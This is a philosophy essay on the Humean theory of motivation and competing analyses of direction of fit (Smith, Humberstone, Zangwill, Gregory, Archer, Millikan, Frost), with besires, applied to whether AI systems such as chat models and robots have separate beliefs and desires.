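# Beliefs, desires and direction of fit in AI systems

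## Beliefs, desires and the two directions of fit

According to the Humean theory of motivation, every action comes from two separate mental states, a belief about how things are and a desire for them to be some way. A belief without a desire moves nobody to act. Philosophers often distinguish the two states by their direction of fit. People ought to change their beliefs to match the world, and they try to change the world to match their desires. Both ideas come from the study of human action. For AI systems, they raise the question of whether behaviour that looks purposeful requires two kinds of state, or whether one kind can play both roles.

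If a user asks a chat model for a poem in the style of a living poet, the model might decline and offer a poem in a plain style instead. One could say that the model wants to avoid imitating living writers. One could also say that it firmly expects an AI assistant to respond this way, and that its reply is simply the text it expects. The second description has some basis in how these systems work. According to the *persona selection model*, an account of chat models by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the user's request fills one turn of a dialogue, and the system completes the next turn by simulating how a character called the Assistant would respond.

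### The Humean theory

The Humean theory of motivation holds that action requires both a belief and a desire, that the two are distinct states, and that belief alone never motivates. It is named after David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone can never be a motive to action.

Hume reaches this conclusion by asking what reason does. Some reasoning is abstract, like arithmetic, and nobody acts on arithmetic alone. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts. Other reasoning traces causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another does not motivate someone who cares about neither. Reason can therefore direct an impulse but cannot supply one. Hume then infers that reason cannot hold an impulse back either, since only a contrary impulse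 could do that. This is why he calls reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume's second argument is that passions cannot contradict the truth because they don't represent anything. He thinks being angry no more refers to something than being over five feet tall does. Modern versions of the theory usually reject this. They describe a desire as a desire that something be so, and direction of fit makes sense only if desires have this kind of content, because otherwise there would be nothing for the world to match.

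The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the pairing of belief and desire its familiar modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind and believes that the action is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together the primary reason and argues that it causes the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

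Davidson also notices that people rarely mention both the belief and the desire when they explain an action. A sailor who says she eases the jib "because that will stop the mainsail from backing" mentions only a belief, since it is obvious that she wants to stop it. Similarly, explaining the refusal in the poem example by an expectation about assistants does not by itself show that no desire was at work. A Humean can reply that the model expects an assistant to decline and wants to do what an assistant does. There are therefore three candidate explanations: a desire not to imitate poets, with a belief that declining avoids it; an expectation about assistants, with a desire to conform to it; and an expectation that produces the text without any desire. A Humean cannot accept the third as an explanation of an action.

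Whether the Humean theory of motivation rules out an AI system that acts without desires depends on the theory's scope. Some Humeans think it is a conceptual truth about all possible agents. If they are right, a system with no desires does not act at all, whatever its output looks like. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), Neil Sinhababu defends the theory as a truth about human beings and the actions they are psychologically capable of, but not as a necessary truth. On his version, an AI system could be an exception, and we would have to examine the system to find out.

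### What counts as a desire

The theory does not require that desires feel like anything. Hume himself held that some desires, such as kindness to children, are calm, and that people know them more by their effects than by any sensation and so easily mistake them for reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) makes a similar point. Someone who desires tea will typically make some, feel an urge for it, enjoy the thought of it and find her mind returning to it, but on the most widely held theory only the disposition to act is essential.

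"Desire" here has the broad sense of Davidson's pro attitudes, which include wants and urges, but also moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, social conventions, and public and private goals, so long as they are attitudes of the agent toward some kind of action. They can last a lifetime or a moment, and they need not involve approval. A man may have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint and never believe, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing. The theory would therefore not exclude a model's aversion to pastiche, or its settled tendency to keep to the conventions of its role, just because these are unemotional or conventional.

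Some critics object that if "desire" means any state that can cause action together with a belief about means, the theory is true but uninteresting. Sinhababu replies with a richer notion, on which desires motivate action, bring pleasure and displeasure, draw attention to their objects and grow stronger when the person imagines those objects vividly. A machine that felt no pleasure would lack desires in this sense, whatever the direction of fit of its states. The question about the poem therefore remains open only if "desire" is understood in a thinner sense.

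*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire in its discussion of whether AI agents built on language models have either. For Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Neither definition mentions a feeling, but each mentions the other state, so a single piece of behaviour fits many pairs of belief and desire. A woman who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or she may want to look prepared and expect sun. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories it considers, including Stalnaker's, suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires. This leaves open which beliefs and desires explain a given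 reply, and whether the system has separate internal states for the two.

The definition of desire also needs to mention belief, because a disposition to produce a result is not enough for a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who tends to stutter but has no desire to. Similarly, a chat model may open every answer with the same word without wanting to use that word. Evidence of a desire would be a tendency to do whatever the model believes will bring about some result, even when the means change.

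### Anscombe's two lists

The image behind direction of fit comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists have "butter" on them, but the man bought margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. The detective's mistake is in his record. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the detective repairs a mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in his basket.

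The two lists may match word for word. They differ in how each relates to the basket, so nobody could tell from the paper alone which was the plan and which was the record. Similarly, if some part of a network carries the information "the assistant declines", that does not settle whether the part works as a record or as a plan.

Philosophers apply this contrast to minds as well as lists. A belief has mind-to-world fit, which means that it should change if it doesn't match the world. A desire has world-to-mind fit, which means that a mismatch gives the person reason to change the world instead. For example, someone who believes that the window is shut but feels a draught should drop the belief, while someone who wants it shut can keep the desire and shut the window.

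Frost's (2012) dissertation on Anscombe's distinction describes it as one between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance. Readers usually understand it in terms of direction of fit, though Anscombe did not use that phrase and her subject was intention more than desire. She also separated expressions of intention from predictions, although the two can share a grammatical form. "I am going to sneeze" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to close the window" normally expresses an intention, as we can tell because one can ask "Why?" and expect the speaker's reason for doing it. A chat model's sentence "I won't imitate a living poet" could grammatically be either. It could express an intention, or it could be the most probable line for the Assistant at that point in the dialogue.

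### Terms from machine learning

Whether anything in an AI system resembles one list or the other depends on the system's parts. A cleaning robot that must find its way back to a charger can illustrate most of the technical terms for these parts.

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, usually by giving each action a probability. At the junction in the hall, for example, it might turn left nine times in ten and right one time in ten. Reward is a number that measures how well the robot did, say 1 when it docks and 0 otherwise. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, or from an action taken in it. If each run ends when the robot docks, and it docks in 80 percent of the runs that pass through the junction, the value of the junction is 0.8, even though the robot earns no reward at the junction itself. A world model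 predicts what will happen after an action in a given situation, for instance that a left turn at the junction leads to the kitchen.

The robot's world model resembles a belief because, like the detective's list, it is meant to match the world. Reward is harder to equate with desire, because designers often use it only during training, and the finished robot may not contain it. The policy is harder still to classify. The rule "left at the junction" is good only because the charger lies to the left, so it depends on the facts like a belief, but it also directs the robot's movement, which is closer to the role of a desire.

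In probability, a prior is the set of probabilities a system starts from before new evidence arrives. If the kitchen door was open on 60 of the last 100 mornings, the robot might start from a 60 percent probability that it is open today. Conditioning means working out probabilities on the supposition that some statement is true. If the kitchen light was on during 50 of the 60 mornings with the door open and 10 of the 40 with it shut, then the light was on during 60 mornings in total. Supposing that the light is on, the probability of an open door is therefore 50 out of 60, or about 83 percent. The calculation is the same whether or not anyone has seen the light, so a designer can also suppose that the robot reached its charger and work out which turn it probably took on the way.

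A language model processes text that a program has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Next-token prediction is the task of giving a probability to every token that might come next. After "The kettle is", for example, the model might give "on" a probability of 30 percent and "boiling" 20 percent. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

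A wrong prediction changes different things in training and in ordinary use. During training, an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make that token more probable. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed, but an unexpected next word, such as "broken", still affects what the model predicts for the rest of the conversation. Anyone who asks whether a model's states change to fit the world therefore has to specify whether they mean changes to its weights or to its predictions within a conversation.

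Developers train chat models in two phases. Pre-training teaches the network to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then adjusts how the Assistant responds. For Anthropic, this means promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. Anthropic describes the Assistant before post-training as pure roleplay, and proposes that the basic picture of a system simulating a character still holds afterwards.

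### Why the answer matters

Different explanations of the refusal lead to different predictions. Suppose the user shows the model convincing evidence that assistants on this service write imitations every day. If the model declined only because it expected assistants to decline, it should drop that expectation and write the poem. If it declined because it wanted to spare living poets, the evidence gives it no reason to drop that desire, because it only shows how assistants behave.

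The test does not cleanly separate beliefs from desires, because a desire that rests on a belief can also change in the face of evidence. Hume gives the example of longing for a fruit because he thinks it delicious: "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." Similarly, a model might object to imitating the poet only because it believes the poet objects, and a letter of permission would then end its reluctance.

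The same choice matters in practice for developers. The longer post on *the persona selection model* recommends reasoning about AI psychology in human terms and adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. This advice makes sense if a model's conduct follows from its picture of the Assistant. The post leaves open whether there are sources of agency outside the Assistant. If there are, developers can predict the system's behaviour from the Assistant's character only while those sources favour the same behaviour.

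The other question is whether better knowledge could by itself change what a system pursues. Philosophers raise it about moral judgment. If moral judgments are beliefs and motivate by their own nature, then some beliefs motivate on their own, and the Humean theory is false. In that case, a system that learned enough about right and wrong might act on that knowledge without any prior desire to be good.

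The Humean's three claims are about what produces an action, so someone could accept all three and still think that reasoning creates new desires from scratch. Sinhababu rules this out by adding the principle that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Learning that the fruit is bitter ends the longing for it because the longing depended on a desire for something delicious, and that desire remains. By the same principle, a system could reason its way to a new aim only by drawing on an aim it already had. Retraining could still change its aims, since retraining is not reasoning by the system.

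Rejecting the Humean theory would not refute the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reports Bostrom's argument that the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory, although it sounds like a consequence of it, and could be true under other philosophical theories. Even if a belief about what is good had some power to motivate a system, a stronger desire might outweigh it, and a very capable system might never form the belief.

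## Competing analyses of direction of fit

Anscombe's two lists illustrate the difference between belief and desire but do not define it. We need a definition to tell whether a state inside a robot or a chat model works like the shopper's list or the detective's. Descriptive accounts define the difference by what beliefs and desires tend to do when the world does not match them, while normative accounts define it by what ought to happen then. The philosopher Mark Platts gave a much-quoted normative version in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), writing that the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. Frost finds the qualification unsurprising, since there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit a desire to murder someone out of curiosity.

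### Smith's dispositional account

Michael Smith gave the best-known descriptive account, in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) and *The Moral Problem* (1994). He compares how a belief that p and a desire that p, where p is any statement, respond to a perception with the content that not p. The belief tends to disappear, while the desire tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p. For example, a woman who sees her gate swinging open will normally stop believing that it is shut, but if she wants it shut, she will go and close it.

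Smith writes "a perception with the content that not p" rather than "a perception that not p" because he is trying to explain what beliefs and desires are, so he cannot use either notion in the explanation. We would not say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believed it was wet, so "a perception that not p" would already bring in belief. She can have a perception with the content that the road is wet without believing it, as when the road looks wet to her but she takes the look to be an illusion.

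Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's wording avoids circularity only by allowing counterexamples. If the incoming state is a belief that not p, or entails one, then Smith is explaining belief in terms of belief. If it is a mere appearance that not p, it will remove the belief that p only when the person trusts it. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A defender might propose an intermediate state, such as a perception that the person treats as evidence against p. But to treat it as evidence against p is to judge that it is evidence against p, and that judgment is a belief.

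Sobel and Copp add cases against Smith's account of both belief and desire. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole grants that the problem of evil makes it appear that God does not exist, but still believes in God. Jim lets no appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. On Smith's account, none of them seems to believe what they think they believe. Sue is a fair-weather fan of the 49ers, an American football team. Her support disappears when she sees them losing, so on Smith's account it looks like a belief that they will win, even though she clearly wants them to win while it lasts.

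More serious desires can be like Sue's. *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law, 2007) cites the economist Amartya Sen's report that Indian women typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier when judged from outside. Sen suggests that the women had become content with poorer health because they knew that less health care was available to them. Philosophers call such a desire an adaptive preference because it changes once the person sees that she will not get what she wanted.

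Smith replies to some problem desires by suggesting that a desire that p also shows itself in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with p as the prize. Sue might still buy a ticket for a 49ers win. Sobel and Copp answer that a lottery cannot deliver some things people want. Sue wants her team to beat its opponents in a contest, and a prize that awarded them the win would not give her that.

A defender can also appeal to the word "tends". Sugar tends to dissolve in water, even if a particular lump stays whole because the water is already saturated. Perhaps every belief likewise tends to give way to contrary perceptions, and something blocks this tendency in the apparent counterexamples. This reply handles Fred's case fairly well, since rain on his face would presumably change his mind. Law thinks it fails for illusions. Suppose a teacher draws two lines with a metre-stick, checks that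 they are equal, and then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, so that one line looks longer. He still believes that they are equal, and there is no reason to say that his belief had a tendency to vanish that something blocked.

Sobel and Copp also consider defining a belief that p as whatever tends to give way to some state, of whatever kind, with the content that not p. This definition would be too broad, because it would count some intentions and desires as beliefs. An intention to visit Paris tends to give way to a new desire not to go, and a desire to see Paris can give way to a settled contentment with not having seen it.

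The most promising defence is to weaken the account's claims. Smith presents it as a rough statement of one part of the difference, and he remarks in a footnote that it may be better to speak directly about patterns of dispositions. Sobel and Copp themselves allow that belief and desire may differ in a range of roles, including their role in inference. If so, the counterexamples show that no single disposition settles whether a state is a belief or a desire, but dispositions could still be good evidence.

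This defence leaves the Humean with a problem, though, because Smith's account does not rule out besires, single states that both represent how things are and motivate, and that cannot be split into a belief and a desire. Frost points out that the account contains three dispositions. Beliefs tend to disappear on a contrary perception, while desires tend to endure it and to make the person act. Smith is right that no state could tend both to disappear and to endure in the same circumstances. But a state could disappear on a contrary perception and still move the person to act for as long as it lasted, and Sue's support for the 49ers comes close to this.

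### Humberstone's second-order intentions

Lloyd Humberstone, in "Direction of Fit" (1992), located the difference in what people intend about their own states. In the notation that Frost reproduces, B stands for believing, W for wanting in a broad sense, ¬ for "not", and the slash for "given that":

- For a belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)
- For a desire: Intend (p / Wp)

Humberstone holds that background intentions are part of what makes a state a belief or a desire. On his view, someone who believes that the gate is shut intends not to believe it if the gate is not shut, while someone who wants the gate shut intends that it be shut if she wants it to be.

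The slash matters because it fixes whether the mental state or the world has to change. Suppose the woman intended only to make the sentence "if the gate is not shut, I do not believe that it is" true. She could do that by shutting the gate, which would change the world to suit her belief. The conditional intention takes the open gate as given, so she can fulfil it only by dropping the belief. Similarly, the intention for desire takes the wanting as given, so she cannot fulfil it by ceasing to want.

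However, people can have desires without the matching intention. A man may be disgusted by his own wish to hurt a rival and have no intention that the rival come to harm. Humberstone concedes that "intend" is too strong for such cases, but Frost complains that he never supplies the right word. The account is also circular, since intentions themselves have world-to-mind fit. Humberstone acknowledges the circularity and defends his account against one version of the objection. A circular account might still show how belief, desire and intention are related, but it would not help someone who was unsure whether a machine had intentions.

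### Normative accounts

Frost suggests that Humberstone could avoid the circularity by replacing "Intend" with "Standard". The formulas would then describe how things ought to go, whether or not anyone intends it. Frost rejects this too, but other philosophers have defended accounts based on norms.

Nick Zangwill's 1998 account distinguishes beliefs from desires by what makes them rational and what they make rational. As Sobel and Copp report it, a state with the content that p is a belief only if the perceptual experience that p would make the state rational, and a desire only if the state would by itself make it rational to intend to bring p about. This account has an advantage over Smith's because it allows for the fact that people often fail to do what is rational. If Nicole irrationally keeps a belief she ought to give up, it still counts as a belief.

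Sobel and Copp object that Zangwill's account faces the same problem with illusions. His experience that p must make a belief rational without itself being a belief, and experiences that the person distrusts do not seem to do that. They also think that he has the order of explanation backwards. Murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killings that count as murder. Similarly, they argue, experience bears on beliefs because of what beliefs are like, for instance because believing something means taking it to be true. A normative difference between belief and desire would then rest on a descriptive difference that we still have to find.

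Zangwill (2009) restates his view in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, where he holds that the requirements of rationality can be outweighed. An experience as of a dagger makes it somewhat rational to believe that there is a dagger, even for a man who knows that he is hallucinating and so should not believe it, all things considered. This is plausible for an unexpected hallucination, but it is less clear that a driver who has seen a thousand false puddles has even a weak reason to think that the road is wet. On the order of explanation, Zangwill still holds that the norms are essential to the attitudes, though he allows that physical states might realise them.

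Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, explains direction of fit in terms of reasons. On his account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar's 2025 conference talk, *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's fuller definition of desire. A state is a desire that P if, should P not be the case, the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make P the case. A subjective reason depends on how things look to the person, so someone who thinks that a bottle contains medicine has a subjective reason to drink from it even if it contains bleach. Paar prefers this account to Smith's and Humberstone's, and argues that it suits theories that define value in terms of reasons.

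Gregory argues that his account avoids two of Sobel and Copp's objections. Frost raises a different worry about any such account. If we already understand how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, we do not need direction of fit to explain the difference, and if we do not, appealing to reasons will not help. Frost also doubts that every desire gives the person who has it a reason to satisfy it. Calling the reason "subjective" softens that claim, but a defender of Gregory would still have to say that a desire to murder out of curiosity gives some reason, however weak, to commit murder.

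Even if a normative account is correct, it may not support a Humean who thinks that no state can have both directions of fit. Law argues that one state with one content can have both, because the norms for beliefs and the norms for desires are of different kinds. He imagines that someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the wall. If you come to believe it, the evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it. But the money gives you no reason to make any pixies march, so the belief does not meet Gregory's definition of a desire. Still, nothing in Gregory's two conditions prevents one state from meeting both, so the Humean needs a further argument.

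### Archer's two-content analysis

The analyses so far identify a belief as an attitude that gives way, or ought to, when it is false. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, thinks this confuses direction of fit with aiming at truth. Assuming and fantasising seem to have the same direction of fit as believing, because they also represent things as being a certain way. But a person who pretends to be Harry Potter at a fantasy convention does not have to stop because he is not Harry Potter. According to Archer, beliefs answer to the facts because they aim at truth, and an attitude can share their direction of fit without sharing that aim.

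Archer analyses direction of fit in terms of inference instead of revision. If the office door's being shut means that Professor Smith is away, one can infer Smith's absence from the statement "The office door is shut", but can infer nothing about Smith from the command "Shut the office door!" Many philosophers would nonetheless say that the two utterances share the content that the office door is shut. They differ in force, since a speaker asserts that content in one and commands it in the other.

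Archer distinguishes an attitude's propositional content, which a belief and a desire may share, from its psychological content, which combines the proposition with the way the attitude presents it. On his view, an attitude is belief-like if and only if it has the inferential properties of a statement, and desire-like if and only if it has those of a command. The man at the convention can validly infer that Voldemort killed his parents, so his fantasy is belief-like. Commands support inferences too, since "Take the bus or walk!" and "Do not take the bus!" together seem to yield "Walk!" But such an inference guarantees that anyone who obeys the premises also obeys the conclusion, rather than that the conclusion is true if the premises are.

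One problem is that Archer defines belief-like attitudes as those whose psychological content can be true or false. Sobel and Copp object that a related normative proposal relies on the difference between states that can be true and states that can only be satisfied, which direction of fit is supposed to explain. Archer can reply that we can at least observe inferences. Suppose a program has a record that the door is shut and a goal of having the door shut. If it infers that Smith is away from the office using the record but not the goal, it treats the two differently.

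His analysis also guards against the mistake of treating a state as a desire just because it persists when it doesn't match the world. For example, a robot planning a route may represent itself as being in the kitchen while it is still in the hall. That representation persists although it is false, but it may only be part of a supposition about where a left turn would lead.

### What the state is for

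The philosopher David Velleman distinguishes beliefs from choices by the direction of causation. On his account, facts cause the beliefs that represent them, while choices cause the facts they represent. Frost replies that some beliefs also bring about what they represent. For example, a man's belief that he is a failure can help make him one, but it is still a belief. Beliefs about the future raise the opposite difficulty, since future events do not cause present beliefs.

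In Velleman's more careful version, mechanisms that aim at truth regulate our beliefs. The man's belief that he is a failure counts as a belief because of the purpose of those mechanisms, regardless of the belief's effects. Frost objects that this gives up the symmetry between the two directions of fit, because it relates beliefs to mechanisms but choices to what they represent.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains what a state is for in terms of biological function. On her account, a trait's function is roughly what earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it still exists. A sperm cell's function is to fertilise an egg, although nearly every sperm cell fails. A belief-like state can guide an animal successfully, in the normal way, only if it corresponds to how things are. A desire-like state has the function of bringing about what it represents. Like the normative accounts,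 Millikan's allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function.

Frost objects to biological norms in general on the grounds that a false belief or an unfulfilled desire might be wonderful for survival. A defender of Millikan can answer that functions depend on history, not on what is useful on one occasion. A false belief that saves someone's life by luck still came from a system that evolution kept because it often produced true beliefs. This answer is weaker if some kinds of false belief were regularly useful, because evolution might then have kept them because they were false.

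In an AI system, design and training can play the role that evolution plays in Millikan's account, but they can conflict. Suppose engineers want part of the charging robot's network to estimate the distance to the charger, but they train the whole robot only on whether it docks. If underestimating the distance keeps the robot from stopping too soon, training may favour a signal that is regularly wrong. The engineers would call this signal a bad estimate, even though it does what training selected it for, which is to keep the robot moving.

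### Doubts about the whole idea

Frost thinks the problem is more fundamental than the details of any definition. The phrase "direction of fit" suggests a single relation that can run either way. In schematic notation, a belief would involve Ought-to-Fit (mind, world) and a desire would involve Ought-to-Fit (world, mind), differing only in order. Frost argues that no relation behaves like this.

The norm for beliefs applies to every belief, but the norm for desires sometimes has nothing to apply to. Frost takes from Anscombe the case of a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to compare with his intention. The two sides also differ in form, since people believe that something is so but intend to do something. If desires, like beliefs, could take any statement as their content, someone could desire that 2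 + 2 = 4, and desire would lose its essential connection with action.

Frost also finds it petulant to think that the world ought to fit a desire. Someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans might complain that they ought to fit, but the complaint is misplaced because jeans cannot notice a problem and correct it. It makes more sense to assess what the person does. Anscombe describes someone who says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. The mistake is in the performance, and the person's beliefs may all be correct. Frost concludes that the proper counterpart of a belief is an event, the attempt to carry out an intention, and that philosophers were wrong to look for a second kind of mental state.

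Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, also reject the mirror image, arguing that attitudes and purposeful activities all face constraints in both directions. A carpenter, for example, builds a shelf to a plan but has to adapt the plan to the wood. Others doubt the standard view of desire in particular. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, count the claim that the world should conform to our desires as one of these dogmas. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, goes further and denies that desires have world-to-mind fit. On its account, desires represent how good or bad the options are for the organism, so they can be correct or incorrect, just as beliefs can.

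These criticisms count against the idea that belief and desire are opposite forms of one relation, but they do not show that the two are alike. The woman's belief about her gate still changes when she looks out of the window, and her desire still makes her walk down the path. Frost recommends studying any interesting differences directly, without assuming that they mirror each other. This seems right for AI systems, because a system might resemble a believer in one respect and a desirer in another.

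### Which analyses can apply to a machine

Smith's account is the easiest to apply to machines. It concerns what happens to a state when a contrary perception arrives, and an engineer can describe a camera image or a line of typed text without mentioning belief, so she can set up the test without circularity. Illusions are still a problem, because a robot may rightly ignore its camera in bright sunlight, as the driver ignores the puddles. The engineer therefore has to find out how much weight the robot gives to an input before she concludes anything from its failure to respond. Giving weight to an input is much like believing it, so Sobel and Copp would not accept the result as a definition of belief, though it can still work as a test.

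On Smith's description, a desire endures when the world doesn't match it and disposes the system to do something about the mismatch. The engineer also has to check for both. A language model's weights stay the same whatever a user types, and a broken gauge's needle stays the same whatever it is connected to, but neither is a desire merely because it endures.

Humberstone's account would apply only to a machine that had intentions about its own beliefs and desires. Few people would say that a charging robot has such intentions, and whether a chat model has them is part of the dispute.

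The normative accounts need someone to whom the norms apply. Zangwill says explicitly that the requirements fall on the person who has an attitude, not on the attitude itself. Gregory's definition likewise refers to a "you" to whom the desire gives a reason. Frost argues that such norms apply only to something that can be sensitive to what they require and adjust itself accordingly. A robot that detects and corrects errors in its map has at least the beginnings of this capacity, though one could also say that it simply runs an updating procedure and that the norms apply only to its makers.

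Zangwill would not exclude machines for being physical, since he allows that physical states could realise rational norms. He would not exclude a machine for being irrational either, because on his view someone can be subject to a requirement without being disposed to meet it. But this makes his account hard to use as a test. If a machine has beliefs, it is subject to the norms for beliefs, and we cannot first look for the norms and then infer the beliefs. We can check whether its states respond to evidence and guide action, but those are descriptive facts.

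### Four questions to ask of a system

The disputes leave four questions that one can put to a state in any system without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

1. *When the state and the world disagree, does the state change?* This comes from Smith's description of belief. The driver and the Müller-Lyer lines add the condition that the system must give weight to the contrary input. Archer's cases add another, that the state must not be a mere supposition.
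2. *Does the system act to remove the disagreement?* This comes from Smith's description of desire. It is a separate question because a state can endure a mismatch without moving the system to do anything.
3. *What did design or training shape the state to do?* This comes from accounts like Millikan's. It keeps the normative accounts' allowance for error without requiring that the machine itself be subject to reasons. A robot's map of the house is still a map when it is wrong.
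4. *Can the factual part and the motivating part vary separately?* This comes from the failure of Smith's account, and of the normative ones, to rule out a besire. If one can change what the robot represents about the charger's position without changing whether it seeks the charger, and the other way round, then the robot has something like a separate belief and desire. If every change to one alters the other, a single state may be doing both jobs.

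An attitude can resemble a belief in one respect and a desire in another. Sue's support for the 49ers changes with the score, as a belief would, and while it lasts it makes her cheer them on, as a desire would. To decide whether she has one state or two, we would have to know whether she could see that they were losing and still want them to win.

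## Theories that deny separate desires

A woman judges that she ought to visit her sick father, and she goes. A Humean explains the visit by her judgment together with a desire, perhaps a desire to do what she ought. Opponents of the Humean theory of motivation offer three other explanations, which are easy to confuse. One is that her belief that she ought to go moved her without any prior desire. Another is that her judgment was a besire rather than only a belief. A third is that she did desire to go, but this desire was itself a belief, such as the belief that she had a reason to go.

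### Beliefs that motivate

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that people want to do whatever they intentionally do, but denies that the wanting always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, come over a person. Others, which Nagel calls motivated desires, arise because the person sees a reason for something. Suppose a woman learns that she will be working in Rome next year and enrols in an Italian course. She wants to learn Italian, but only because she sees that she will need it. On Nagel's view, her belief about next year explains both the desire and the enrolment. Wiest (2007), in *Why Cannot My Beliefs Fit?*, treats Nagel's distinction as a key step in the rationalist case against Humeans.

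PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* gives a moral example with the same structure, in which someone's belief that she is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam directly produces a desire to give it. A philosopher who accepts this description can still agree that every action needs a desire. She need only reject Sinhababu's principle that reasoning changes a desire only if another desire is among the premises. Sinhababu would look for an older desire behind the Italian course, such as a wish for life in Rome to go well. The enrolment is not evidence for either explanation, because both predict it.

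Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Moral Reasons* (1993), explaining an action by two beliefs, one about how things are and one about how they would be if the person acted. For example, a father sees that the baby is near the stairs and that closing the gate would keep her safe. For Dancy, the father's desire to close the gate is just his being moved by these beliefs, so it cannot be one of the things that move him. A Humean will object that another man could have the same two beliefs and leave the gate open. Dancy answers that a belief that can motivate on its own need not do so every time.

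Humeans also have a reply to cases in which people seem to act against all their desires. The Humean philosopher David Lewis imagines someone who votes to hire a disagreeable candidate over a pleasant one because the disagreeable one is slightly better at philosophy. The voter takes no pleasure in the prospect. Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold, and that the wish to hire the best candidate is a cold one. This protects the Humean theory, but only by using "desire" in its thin sense.

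In *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, Bromwich (2009) argues that all beliefs can motivate, including those with no moral content. She imagines a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, though she has no desire to deceive anyone. She then says she hadn't realised any marine turtles were dying out, and she doesn't expect an article on flatbacks to mention the danger. It is hard to see in what sense Margot has the belief. Bromwich concludes that having a belief involves being disposed to act, think and feel as if it were true.

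This seems right about belief, but it may not be enough to refute the Humean. Someone who believes that turtles are endangered will normally say so when asked, but perhaps only because she wants to give honest answers. She can have no desire to deceive and still have other desires. To make her point, Bromwich would need a case in which Margot had no desires bearing on the conversation and her belief still led her to answer.

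### Besires

J. E. J. Altham introduced the word "besire" in 1986, but many philosophers associate the idea with John McDowell's work on virtue from the late 1970s. McDowell holds that a virtuous person's view of a situation can be enough to explain what she does. For example, a kind host sees that a guest is shy and ill at ease, and goes over to talk to him. McDowell denies that a callous host could see the situation in exactly the same way and merely lack a desire to help. He also thinks the kind host does not weigh the guest's discomfort against the pleasure of staying where she is, because her view of the situation "silences" that competing reason.

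Bromwich accepts Smith's point that a state with both directions of fit toward a single content would be incoherent. But believing that adultery is wrong disposes someone to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. The belief should fit the moral status of adultery, and the world should fit a different content, that she is faithful. Because the two contents differ, the belief can have both directions of fit without this incoherence.

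Bromwich also doubts that besires are a new kind of mental state. If moral beliefs motivate by their nature, "besire" may just be another name for a moral belief. But the word still marks the real question of whether the part that represents and the part that motivates can exist separately.

Smith argues that a moral belief can exist without the motivation that usually accompanies it, drawing on Michael Stocker's (1979) discussion of depression. Suppose a man has always given time to a local charity because he believes that he should. He becomes depressed and no longer feels any inclination to go, though he still believes that he should. Smith argues that if the belief can survive without the motivation, the two were distinct even before the depression. On this view, the virtuous person has ordinary beliefs and desires, and she acts reliably on her moral beliefs because being virtuous includes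 having certain desires.

Bromwich replies that Smith assumes what he needs to prove, since we know from ordinary experience only that depressed people say they still hold their moral beliefs. She cites clinical studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and viewed themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. So depression may also damage the man's belief, or his understanding of it. This gives Smith more to prove, but having an unduly bleak view of one's future is different from losing a moral belief. A depressed man who blames himself for neglecting the charity seems to believe quite firmly that he ought to be there.

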